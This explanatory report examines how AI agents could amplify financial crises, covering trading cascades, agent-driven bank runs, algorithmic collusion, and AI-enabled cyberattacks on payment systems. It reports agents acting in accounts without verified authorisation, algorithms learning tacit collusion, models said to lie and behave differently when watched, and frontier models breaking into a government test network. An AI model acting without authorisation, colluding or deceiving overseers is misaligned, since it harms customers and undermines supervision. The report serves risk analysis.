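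The available figures measure dependence on suppliers better than dependence on models. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms consider most important, according to the survey in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). The same survey found that three suppliers account for 79% of the firms' cloud and computing relationships. An outage at one of them could affect many firms, but firms that rent computers from the same company may run different models on them. Only 24% of firms reported understanding their suppliers' systems in depth, so many might not know that they share a weakness with their competitors.

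### When one sale triggers another

Agents can also move together because they watch one another. Suppose each sale leads, on average, to *n* further sales. The first sale causes *n* more, these cause *n*², and so on. If *n* is below 1, the expected total is

1 + *n* + *n*² + *n*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *n*).

In a market with 200 agents, *n* is 200 times the chance that any one agent sells in response to a given sale.

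| Chance that an agent responds to a sale | *n* | Expected number of sales, including the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.40% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.45% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.495% | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.50% or more | 1 or more | no limit |

When *n* is 0.9, a 10% increase in agents' likelihood of responding makes the average cascade ten times as large. When *n* is 0.5, the same increase raises the average only from 2 sales to about 2.2. A market can therefore seem insensitive to its traders' nervousness for a long time and then become very sensitive to it.

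Cascades also vary widely in size around this average. If the number of responses to each sale varies at random around an average of 0.9, about 41% of first sales trigger no further sales. The standard deviation is 30 sales, three times the average, because a few cascades are very large. Someone who watched the market only during a quiet month could easily underestimate the danger.

Real cascades end because sellers run out of assets to sell and low prices attract buyers. Agents that buy when prices fall reduce *n*, so the mix of strategies matters as well as the number of agents.

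Two groups of agents can be stable separately but unstable together. Suppose each sale by a fund's agent triggers 0.5 further sales by other funds' agents and 0.6 by banks' agents, while each sale by a bank's agent triggers 0.5 by other banks' agents and 0.6 by funds' agents. Within either group *n* is 0.5, so a cascade would be short, but across both groups it is 1.1, which is above the threshold. A supervisor who tested only the banks' agents would miss this instability.

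Nagaraj and Lee include such a threshold in their models of agent networks. They also model agents that defer to one another, and show that if deference rises under stress, many agents can fail together even without a shared shock. In the arithmetic above, *n* would then rise just when somebody starts to sell.

Economists have estimated something like *n* for ordinary markets. *Quantifying Reflexivity in Financial Markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) estimated that earlier price changes triggered about 30% of price changes in S&P 500 futures in 1998 and more than 70% from 2007, as automated trading spread. *Critical Reflexivity in Financial Markets* (Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, 2013) allowed for slower reactions and found that the figure had been close to 100% all along.

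If Hardiman and colleagues are right, markets have operated near the threshold for years, mostly without crashing. This is possible because the estimates count price changes in both directions, and a fall often triggers a rise. A high estimate is therefore weak evidence that a crash is near. The number of sales that each sale triggers during a panic would be a more useful measure, but panics are too rare and too different from one another to estimate it reliably.

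### Withdrawals and cash

A bank can survive a run as long as it raises cash faster than depositors withdraw it. Suppose a bank has $15 billion in cash and can raise another $5 billion an hour by borrowing against its bonds. If depositors withdraw more than $5 billion an hour, the time the bank has left is its $15 billion divided by the difference between the two hourly rates.

| Withdrawals per hour | Time until the cash runs out |
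|---|---|
| $4 billion | never, while the bank has bonds to borrow against |
| $8 billion | 5 hours |
| $20 billion | 1 hour |
| $65 billion | 15 minutes |

Faster withdrawals can ruin a bank that would have survived if the same depositors had taken out the same amount over a week. In five hours, a bank can call the central bank, move its bonds to a lender and perhaps find a buyer for the whole business, but it can do very little of that in 15 minutes.

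The fast runs that Barr has warned of could begin when agents detect a difference in interest rates or a sign of trouble and move customers' money without waiting for the customers to act. Such runs could happen within minutes, according to 金融界's *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026). Large banks have already found agents trying to act in retail accounts without authorisation the banks could verify.

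AI agents that look for higher interest could weaken banks even without a panic. A household with $20,000 in an account that pays 0.5% gives up $700 a year if another bank pays 4%. Many people never get round to switching. If agents moved the money for them, a bank with $40 billion of such deposits would have to pay about $1.4 billion more a year or lose the deposits. Deposit insurance doesn't prevent this, because depositors would be leaving for a better rate rather than out of fear.

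### The flash crash

On May 6, 2010, a US fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the US market regulators' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the program started at 2:32 p.m. New York time and was designed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The program reacted to this extra trading by selling faster. The futures price fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and the Dow Jones index of leading shares was briefly about 9% below its previous close.

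At 2:45:28 the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and started to recover. The trouble lasted longer in the share market, where more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, including some at a cent a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every transaction in the futures contract on the day of the crash and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern during the crash as before it. So these traders didn't start the fall, and their programs didn't malfunction, but rules that worked well on ordinary days amplified the effect of a large sale. Testing each program in normal conditions would probably not have revealed this risk.

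The causes are still disputed. In 2016, Navinder Sarao, a London trader, pleaded guilty to trying to mislead other traders by placing orders he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. But under either explanation, automated traders reacted to orders that carried little information about what shares were worth.

### Knight Capital and Silicon Valley Bank

Knight Capital, a large US share-trading firm, nearly went bankrupt on August 1, 2012. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm (2013), Knight had installed new software on only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function that kept sending orders because it no longer registered that customers' orders had been filled.

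Knight's faulty system received 212 customer orders and, in about 45 minutes, turned them into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new software from the other seven servers, which made those servers malfunction too. Knight lost more than $460 million and survived only because other financial firms put in $400 million.

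Almost everything in this episode was automated, yet the damage outside Knight was small. Other traders had no reason to copy its mistake, and many profited from it. If several large firms had been running the same faulty software, the damage could have been much greater.

The run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 was different because people made the decisions. The bank announced its bond losses and a plan to raise capital on Wednesday, March 8. The next day, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. The bank expected to lose another $100 billion on Friday, but regulators closed it that morning. Washington Mutual, a much larger bank, lost $16.7 billion in the ten days before it failed in 2008.

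The Silicon Valley Bank run supports the argument about speed better than the argument about similar models. Phones and online banking made the withdrawals fast, but people decided to make them. Most of the money belonged to technology companies, many of which had the same investors, who told them to withdraw it. Shared advice therefore had much the same effect that similar models might have. If each company had used an AI agent, the $42 billion might have left in minutes, or some agents might have judged the danger differently from the investors.

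### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

The best-known experiment on herding had fairly reassuring results. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a classic laboratory study with language models in place of people. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Traders take turns, and each receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time. They can buy, sell or do nothing, and each decision changes the price the next trader sees.

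Suppose the first trader buys and everyone assumes that trader's hint was good, so the price rises to 70. The second trader then receives a bad hint, which cancels out the first and returns the asset's expected value to 50. It is rational for the second trader to sell at 70. A trader who instead buys because the first one did is herding.

The language models made the rational choice in 61% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the financial professionals in the original study. As Cook explains, AI advice might therefore lead to fewer bubbles caused by investors copying one another. But the models also herded when Hansen and Lee told them to maximise their profits in a version of the game where following others was profitable.

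The experiment is much better evidence about whether agents copy each other than about whether they think alike, because each trader's hint came from a separate random draw. In a real market, thousands of agents may read the same announcement. If they all analyze it with the same model, they may sell together even if each one ignores what the others are doing.

Instructions also affect how similarly agents behave. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market in which language models traded shares. The models consistently followed the strategies they were given, whether that meant looking for cheap shares or following trends, and the market sometimes produced bubbles. Firms using the same model could therefore keep some variety in how it trades by giving it different instructions, but that variety would disappear if most firms gave it similar ones.

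Central banks are now running their own experiments. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank of England told Parliament in April that it was using simulations to study herding, and denied that it was waiting to see what happened. By the end of June it was working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to examine whether agents herd and what officials could do about it.

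### Algorithms that learn to collude

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied simpler algorithms that learn only by trial and error. Each one tried different trades, recorded the profits and gradually repeated what had worked. The algorithms couldn't communicate and weren't told to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition.

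The following example is much simpler than their simulations. Two traders learn that a share is worth $12 more than its price, and every million shares they buy raises the price by $1.

| | Shares each buys | Rise in price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 4 million | $8 | $16 million |
| Collusion | 3 million | $6 | $18 million |

When the traders collude, both earn more, but the price reflects only half of the good news instead of two thirds. Either trader could make about $20 million by cheating, which means buying 4.5 million shares while the other buys 3 million. Collusion therefore lasts only if something discourages cheating.

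The algorithms reached this result in two ways. In markets with little random trading, an unusual price probably meant that one algorithm had traded too aggressively. The others responded by trading aggressively for a while, which made cheating unprofitable. In noisier markets, the algorithms all learned to avoid aggressive trades, because they stopped trying them after a chance loss, even if such trades were profitable on average.

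This is strong evidence that algorithms can restrict competition without anyone intending it, but only indirect evidence about crashes. If cooperation broke down after an unusual price, the result could be a sudden burst of trading by everyone. The simulations also gave a few algorithms a very large number of rounds to learn, while real markets have many competitors and keep changing. Regulators are taking the possibility seriously. Barr mentioned tacit collusion in a 2025 speech, *AI and Central Banking*. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports a similar warning from Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, who fears that agents could also threaten the supply of buyers and sellers that other traders rely on.

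### Calm on most days, sudden in a crisis

*Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) argues that AI could make markets calmer in ordinary times and crises more intense. When a shock is small, a capable agent sees that prices have fallen too far and buys. But if the shock threatens the survival of the agent's owner, the agent may conclude that the owner must sell before everyone else. Crises that used to develop over days or weeks could then take minutes or hours.

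Suppose an investor loses 5 by selling now. By staying, the investor gains 2 if others stay and loses 30 if they sell. If *p* is the chance that others sell, staying is better when

2 × (1 − *p*) − 30 × *p* > −5,

that is, when *p* is below about 22%. An agent that puts the chance at 20% does nothing, and one that puts it at 24% sells everything. If agents use similar models, a small piece of bad news can take all of them past 22% together, and each agent's fear of the others then turns out to be correct.

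Human investors face the same calculation, but they estimate the chance differently, and some react late because they are asleep or in meetings. These delays and disagreements keep some buyers in the market. Hansen and Lee's results are only partly reassuring, because an agent that makes more rational decisions will sell sooner when selling first is the best choice.

Danielsson and Uthemann's argument depends on the agents' goals and on what they expect central banks to do. If an agent believes that the central bank will quickly lend to solvent firms, *p* falls and the agent stays in the market. The theory supports the claim that agents can switch suddenly from stabilizing a market to pulling money out of it. It doesn't establish that the switch would happen often, or that agents would be more likely than people to panic.

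The Bank of England is also worried about agents that don't do what their owners want. Its November report mentions recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control single agents and groups of interacting agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes the Financial Policy Committee's concern that agents responding to similar information could increase volatility and the demand for cash as they spread in payments, trading and investment.

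Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, gave a similar warning at the end of June (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, she compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching. If the comparison is right, tests before a crisis may not show how an agent would trade during one.

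### How much trading do agents control?

These dangers require agents that can act without a person's approval, and finance has few such agents so far. The best evidence for this is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey published in October by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets.

| UK firms in the survey | Share |
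|---|---|
| Use AI | 86% |
| Use AI agents | 80% |
| Give agents a high degree of autonomy | 2% |
| Expect agents to execute trades within a year | under 10% |

The first figure comes from Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, and the others from 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026). The Chinese report, which relays a Financial Times article, adds that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself.

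Only about 100 firms answered every question, so 2% means roughly two firms. The survey also counts every firm equally, though one big hedge fund could affect a market more than 50 small insurers. Because large firms can have more effect, it is reassuring that some of the largest traders refuse to hand over decisions to AI.

Other evidence also suggests that autonomous AI trading is still limited. Barr said in Milan that generative AI was not yet widely used for it. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that nearly half of the firms in another survey regularly used generative AI.

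Surveys give different figures for how widely financial firms use agents. In the global survey described in Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, about 21% of financial firms had taken agents beyond the pilot stage, compared with the British figure of 80%. The gap is probably due to different definitions, since a program that summarises emails in several steps may count as an agent in one survey but not in another. The risk of a crash or bank run depends more on how much freedom firms give their agents than on how many firms have them.

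Christine Lagarde, president of the ECB, said at the end of September that most uses of AI agents involve limited autonomy but that agents are beginning to take more discretion in areas such as trading strategies, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Competition could speed this up. If a few firms profit from letting agents trade, others may lose money by waiting for a person's approval.

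Human approval slows down a cascade, because each reaction takes minutes or hours instead of milliseconds, but it does much less about monoculture, where many firms rely on the same model. If that model advises a thousand fund managers to sell and most accept its advice, they will sell on the same day even though a person approved every trade. The survey's low figure for autonomy is therefore good evidence against a crash within seconds, but weak evidence against many firms making the same mistake.

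Older programs remain a danger too. The software involved in the flash crash and Knight's losses could not read or plan, and such software still trades every day.

### Could agents empty a bank?

Agents that manage household deposits still face practical obstacles. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) cites technical hurdles and depositors' inertia, as they may not bother to set up an agent. An agent also needs permission to enter an account, a second account to receive the money and a way past the bank's fraud checks. Banks can limit or delay large transfers. The unauthorised attempts that Barr described show that some agents are already trying to act in accounts, but not that they can move money on a large scale.

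Barr wants banks to verify a customer's consent to each specific action and to use technical controls that limit what agents can do. Stricter checks would slow a run, but they would also delay ordinary customers with good reason to move their money. In *The Mills Review*, the FCA expects consumer tools to develop into agents that carry out financial tasks, and notes that regulation can speed up or restrict that change.

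The first bank run caused by AI agents may start with businesses rather than households. Household deposits are mostly insured, and millions of households would have to withdraw their money to empty a bank. Suppose a bank has 10 million household customers with an average of $5,000 each, and 2,000 business customers with an average of $25 million each. Each group has deposited $50 billion. If a fifth of the businesses let agents manage their cash, 400 agents would control $10 billion, most of it above the insured limit. It would take 2 million household agents to control as much.

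A company's finance staff could connect an agent to several bank accounts and set rules for moving money between them. If many companies used the same treasury software, a warning about a bank could reach all of them at once, much as the investors' advice reached Silicon Valley Bank's customers. The risk of a run could therefore grow quickly even while few households used agents for banking.

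## Could AI-enabled attacks or a failed supplier stop payments and other essential services?

If payment systems stop, depositors can't move money out of any bank, and employers, shops and hospitals can't pay their bills. A cyberattack or a mistake by one company that supplies software or computing to many banks could cause this. In November 2026 Christine Lagarde called cyber threats amplified by AI her biggest immediate concern for global finance, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026).

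### The chain behind a payment

When a customer pays by card, the shop's terminal sends a request over a telecoms network to a payment processor, which passes it through the card network to the customer's bank. The bank checks the account and sends an approval back the same way. The money moves later. Firms first work out who owes what to whom (clearing) and then make the final transfer (settlement), which large banks do between their accounts at the central bank.

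Clearing greatly reduces the cash banks need to settle their debts. If bank A owes bank B 100, B owes C 90 and C owes A 95, paying each debt separately takes 285. After clearing, A and C pay 5 each and B receives 10. If the clearing system fails, the banks have to find much more cash or wait to settle.

Every step also needs electricity, software and computers, which banks increasingly rent from cloud companies. Suppose a payment passes through six systems that fail independently, and each works 99.9% of the time. Each system is down for about 9 hours a year, but at least one is down, blocking the payment, for about 52 hours. Firms can keep a spare for each system, but the spare won't help if the fault is in software or a cloud company that both rely on. Three suppliers dominate cloud computing for UK financial firms, so many spares probably depend on the same companies.

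Two failures in 2025 disrupted banking and payments without any attacker being involved. In October, a fault in one region of Amazon's cloud service disrupted banking apps at Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, as well as the payment app Venmo. Earlier that year, a power cut across Spain and Portugal stopped many card terminals and cash machines for hours.

AI can add another supplier that many firms share. An ECB study described in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) found that AI can expose firms to the same risks even if they use it for different tasks. For example, a bank may use a model to detect fraud while a fund uses the same model to choose shares. If the supplier has an outage, both lose access to the model at once.

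### From a stopped payment to a shortage of cash

Banks pay one another partly out of money they expect to receive the same day. Suppose a large bank normally sends and receives $20 billion an hour. If a fault stops it from sending payments but not from receiving them, it holds $100 billion of other banks' cash after five hours. The other banks may then delay their own payments because they don't know when their money will come back.

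In November 1985 a software fault stopped the Bank of New York from passing government bonds on to buyers. The bank couldn't collect the buyers' money, but it still had to pay the sellers, so it had to borrow more than $22 billion overnight from the Federal Reserve even though it was solvent.

*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, by Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, models a larger disruption, in which an attack stops one of the five most active US banks from sending payments for a day. It estimates that this would affect 38% of the payment network on average. If other banks reacted by hoarding cash, the missing payments could exceed two and a half times daily US GDP. Emergency central bank lending could make the actual damage much smaller, as it did in 1985.

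Other essential services can run out of cash in the same way. In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which handles insurance claims for a large part of the US health system. Hospitals and doctors kept treating patients but couldn't collect payment for weeks, and 94% of hospitals in an American Hospital Association survey reported financial damage. Change Healthcare's owner, UnitedHealth, lent almost $9 billion to hospitals, doctors and other providers, which helped keep them from going bankrupt.

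These were all delays, and the records of who owned what survived. Losing those records would be far more dangerous. According to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, the British government's National Risk Register describes a worst case in which attackers overwrite data at the core of the financial system. Restoring the systems could take years, and people who no longer trusted their account balances might rush to withdraw their money.

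### The outage of July 2024

The largest recent failure of a shared supplier was an accident. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike, a US company whose software protects computers from hackers, sent out a faulty update. CrowdStrike found that the update referred to 21 pieces of data, but the software supplied only 20. When a Windows computer tried to read the 21st, it accessed memory it shouldn't have and crashed. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

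CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had by then disabled about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Recovery took much longer because people often had to repair the computers by hand. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take a thousand people about a year. Thousands of companies made repairs at the same time, and about 97% of the affected software was running again by July 25 and 99% by July 29.

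Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its loss at $500 million. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, including a little over $1 billion for banks. It estimated that insurance would cover only 10–20% of the total.

Some bank customers in Australia and South Africa had trouble making payments. The London Stock Exchange's news service failed, but trading continued. The financial system therefore coped with a very expensive outage, although conditions were favourable. The data were intact, the supplier quickly found the fault, and most computers never received the update. An attacker could choose a worse moment, destroy data and hide the cause.

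### From a small network to a hardened one

AI's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems is the clearest recent example of a capability jump. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that AI can complete. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this time was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The newer estimate implies almost sixfold growth in a year, up from almost threefold.

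AISI also builds ranges, which are simulated company networks, and instructs AI models to break into them. Its small range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it in April 2026. AISI published the results for its hardest range on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

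| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small and weakly defended | Hardened, with stronger security controls |
| Planted way in | Yes | No |
| First models to solve it | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Successful runs | 3 of 10 | 11 of 11 completed runs and 12 of 12 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test network, and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to withstand attacks for much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so it would likely succeed in at least 78% of further attempts on the same network. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

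The conditions favoured the models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to block misuse. Automated security software ran on the computers, but no person or AI responded to intrusions. One Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked recent security fixes. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services. But AISI thinks a larger budget, better tools or human guidance could have improved the models' results.

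In its July report, the Bank of England pointed out that AISI's ranges had been small, undefended networks, and that success there didn't show that AI could reliably attack well-defended targets undetected. It added that firms shouldn't count on such limits lasting. The December result shows that strong security settings alone may no longer keep out the best models, but it still doesn't show that a model can avoid detection. A bank with security staff on duty all night would have about 15 hours to notice the median attack. A small supplier that reads its security alerts on Monday morning might notice only after the attack was over.

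Tests on real products also found limits. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult group. But attackers don't need a high success rate. If one attempt in 100 worked and each attempt cost $168, a success would cost $16,800 on average, far less than a bank could lose.

### Defenders ahead, suppliers down or a growing backlog

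The Bank of England set out three scenarios in July, which depend on how much further AI improves, how soon attackers get it and how fast firms fix their weaknesses.

| Scenario | AI in attackers' hands | Firms' response | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders stay ahead | Ability improves slowly and is slow to reach attackers | Fast enough to keep the backlog of weaknesses stable | Constant repairs and dependence on a few AI suppliers |
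| Shared suppliers fail | Ability improves but can't reliably beat good defences by itself | Good at large firms, uneven elsewhere | One supplier's failure disrupts many firms |
| Unfixed weaknesses pile up | Ability improves fast and reaches attackers quickly | Too slow | Attacks on several firms at once, or emergency repairs that nobody has tested |

A large bank could do everything right and still lose service if a supplier fails. A supplier that finds an intruder might shut down as a precaution, which would protect its own data but stop the bank's payments. Problems at the telecoms or energy companies that banks depend on could also disrupt service.

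To illustrate the backlog scenario, suppose a bank can fix 300 weaknesses a month and learns of 250 new ones. If AI raises the number it learns of to 500, the backlog grows by 200 a month and reaches 2,400 after a year. Even if the bank then doubles its speed to 600 a month, it needs two years to clear the backlog because 500 new weaknesses still arrive each month. During that time, attackers can use any weakness that remains.

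The evidence since July makes the most favourable scenario less likely, because it requires AI's offensive ability not to improve rapidly. It is less certain how soon attackers will have the level of ability that AISI measured in December. The Bank cites evidence that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag the best closed ones by four to eight months. *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026), a study by four ECB economists, reports that Chinese models matched Mythos on simpler tests four months after its release. Only the most advanced models could pass the harder tests, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). If the lag cited by the Bank also applied to the ability measured in December, open models would have it between April and August 2027.

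### When the repair causes the outage

AI has already increased the number of weaknesses that companies have to fix. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, reported fixing 423 bugs in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. The security company Palo Alto Networks usually publishes fewer than five vulnerabilities a month, but its May 2026 update covered 26, and AI models had found most of them. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, received fixes for more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

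After finding a weakness, staff must check that it is real, find out which of their systems contain it, and write or obtain a fix. They must then test the fix and install it without interrupting service to customers. By May 22 Anthropic had used Mythos to identify 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, but it had reported only 1,596 of them to the people who maintain the programs.

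Each repair also has a small chance of breaking something. A bank that makes ten times as many repairs can expect them to cause ten times as many outages, even if its staff are as careful as before, and more if they rush the tests.

| Changes per month | Chance that a change causes an outage | Average outages per month | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
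| 1,000 | 0.2% | 2 | 86% |

A company can limit the damage from a faulty repair by installing it on a few computers first and waiting to see whether they crash. CrowdStrike's faulty update would have done little harm if it had reached a thousand computers instead of 8.5 million. But the other computers remain open to attack while the company waits. Once a repair is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes, and AI makes that faster too.

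The Bank of England expects repairs to cause more operational disruption in all three scenarios. Such disruption is more likely than a successful AI attack on a major bank, because it requires only that AI keeps finding flaws. It would probably also be less severe, since a company can usually reverse its own faulty change and still has its data.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported in November, the hackers prepared for months, in part by using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

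The tool belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was the only new element of the hack and that the other steps needed no AI. Earlier thefts support this view. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI also linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, after breaking into a computer at one of its software suppliers.

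The Binance theft is therefore weak evidence that AI makes attackers more skilled, but better evidence that a company gives attackers a new way in when it lets an AI tool access valuable systems. Banks that connect AI agents to their payment systems could create the same weakness, even if the agents never trade or move money by themselves.

The loss doesn't appear to have spread to the banking system, which the Federal Reserve described as sound in November. It was large for one company but less than 0.2% of the $4 trillion that Nasdaq shares lost in one week that month. Cryptocurrency is easier to steal than bank deposits because nobody can cancel a completed transfer. When hackers tried to take almost $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, other banks blocked most of the payments, and the thieves got away with $81 million.

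### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

The main official warnings of 2026 focus more on ordinary attacks that hit many firms at once than on new kinds of attack. In May, the IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) warned of correlated failures, because AI makes attackers more likely to find and exploit weaknesses in software that many firms share. A longer IMF study by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, also emphasizes the scale of attacks more than new types. In June, the European Systemic Risk Board raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe", according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

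Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and runs the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors in August that cyber risk was the most immediate concern from frontier AI (FSB, 2026). He asked firms to prepare for disruption at many companies at once, and to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning computers with nothing on them. He also wanted governments to act on how AI companies release powerful models.

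The ECB economists go further than Bailey and expect attackers to have the advantage, at least in the near term. Cheap AI agents lower the cost of attacks, while defenders pay for the most advanced models and have to follow rules that slow their decisions. The economists' data on past attacks are a weak test of this prediction, because the database leaves out many financially motivated ransomware attacks and its criteria became broader in 2023.

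Dave Chismon, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes a similar argument in Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker can let an AI agent try things without caring whether it breaks something, but a bank cares a great deal about that when it lets an agent change its payment system.

Attackers also need only one weakness that the defenders missed. If a company has 10 unfixed weaknesses and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each, the attacker finds at least one about 40% of the time. If AI doubles the chance for each weakness to 10%, the chance of finding at least one rises to 65%. Fixing five of the ten brings it back to about 41%, so equal progress on both sides can cancel out, but only if the company acts as fast as the attacker.

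There is a good case that defenders can do this. The companies that write the most important programs often get the best models before attackers do, and a repair to a shared program protects everyone who installs it. The IMF points out that AI can also find mistakes while programmers are still writing the software. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes weekly sessions in which British government staff used frontier AI to look for flaws in the government's own public code. Old programs contain a limited number of flaws, so attackers could eventually have fewer left to find, unless new code adds flaws faster than defenders fix them.

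The evidence so far doesn't settle the question. At the start of November, British officials had seen many more repairs but no matching rise in attacks exploiting the newly found flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These attacks used familiar weaknesses rather than the newly found flaws, so the two reports can both be true. The two reports suggest that AI currently helps attackers most against organisations that have neglected basic security, as Change Healthcare had when it left a remote login without a second identity check.

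Large banks are probably better protected than that, and they can afford the best models and the staff to use them. Smaller suppliers are in a weaker position. Mozilla could fix 423 bugs in a month, but a small company whose program is essential to 20 banks may have only a few programmers, and some old programs no longer have a supplier. When AI finds a flaw in such a program, an attacker can use it immediately, while the banks must wait for someone to write, test and install a fix.

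## Could these shocks combine into a catastrophe?

Banks could probably survive a crash in AI shares, a wave of defaults by software companies or a day without payments if only one of these happened. Several at once would put banks in much more danger, and the shocks are more likely to coincide if they have a common cause.

The table covers five hypothetical shocks, each with a 10% chance of happening over the next few years. In the first row, the shocks are independent. In the second, there is a 10% chance of a capability jump, and each shock has a 55% chance of happening if the jump comes and 5% if it doesn't, so each shock's overall chance is still 10%.

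| | At least one shock | At least three shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent shocks | 41% | 0.9% |
| Shocks with a common cause | 30% | 6% |

The common cause makes it less likely that anything will go wrong, but about seven times as likely that three or more things will. A supervisor who assessed each risk separately would see no difference between the two cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the similar point that if losses simply add up, common causes don't change the average total, but they can change the chance of several severe losses at once.

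Bank losses can do more harm together than they would separately. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 10, and its regulator requires capital of at least 6% of assets. If it loses 3 on either software loans or bonds, it has capital of 7 left and can carry on lending. If it loses 3 on each, it has capital of 4 and assets of 94, and it must shrink its assets to about 67 unless it finds new capital.

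### One release, several shocks

The same AI model can make several of these shocks more likely. GPT-6 Astra completes about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a standard a client would accept, and it is one of the two models that broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network. A model much better at programming could replace some companies' products, do more of their programmers' work and write better attack code.

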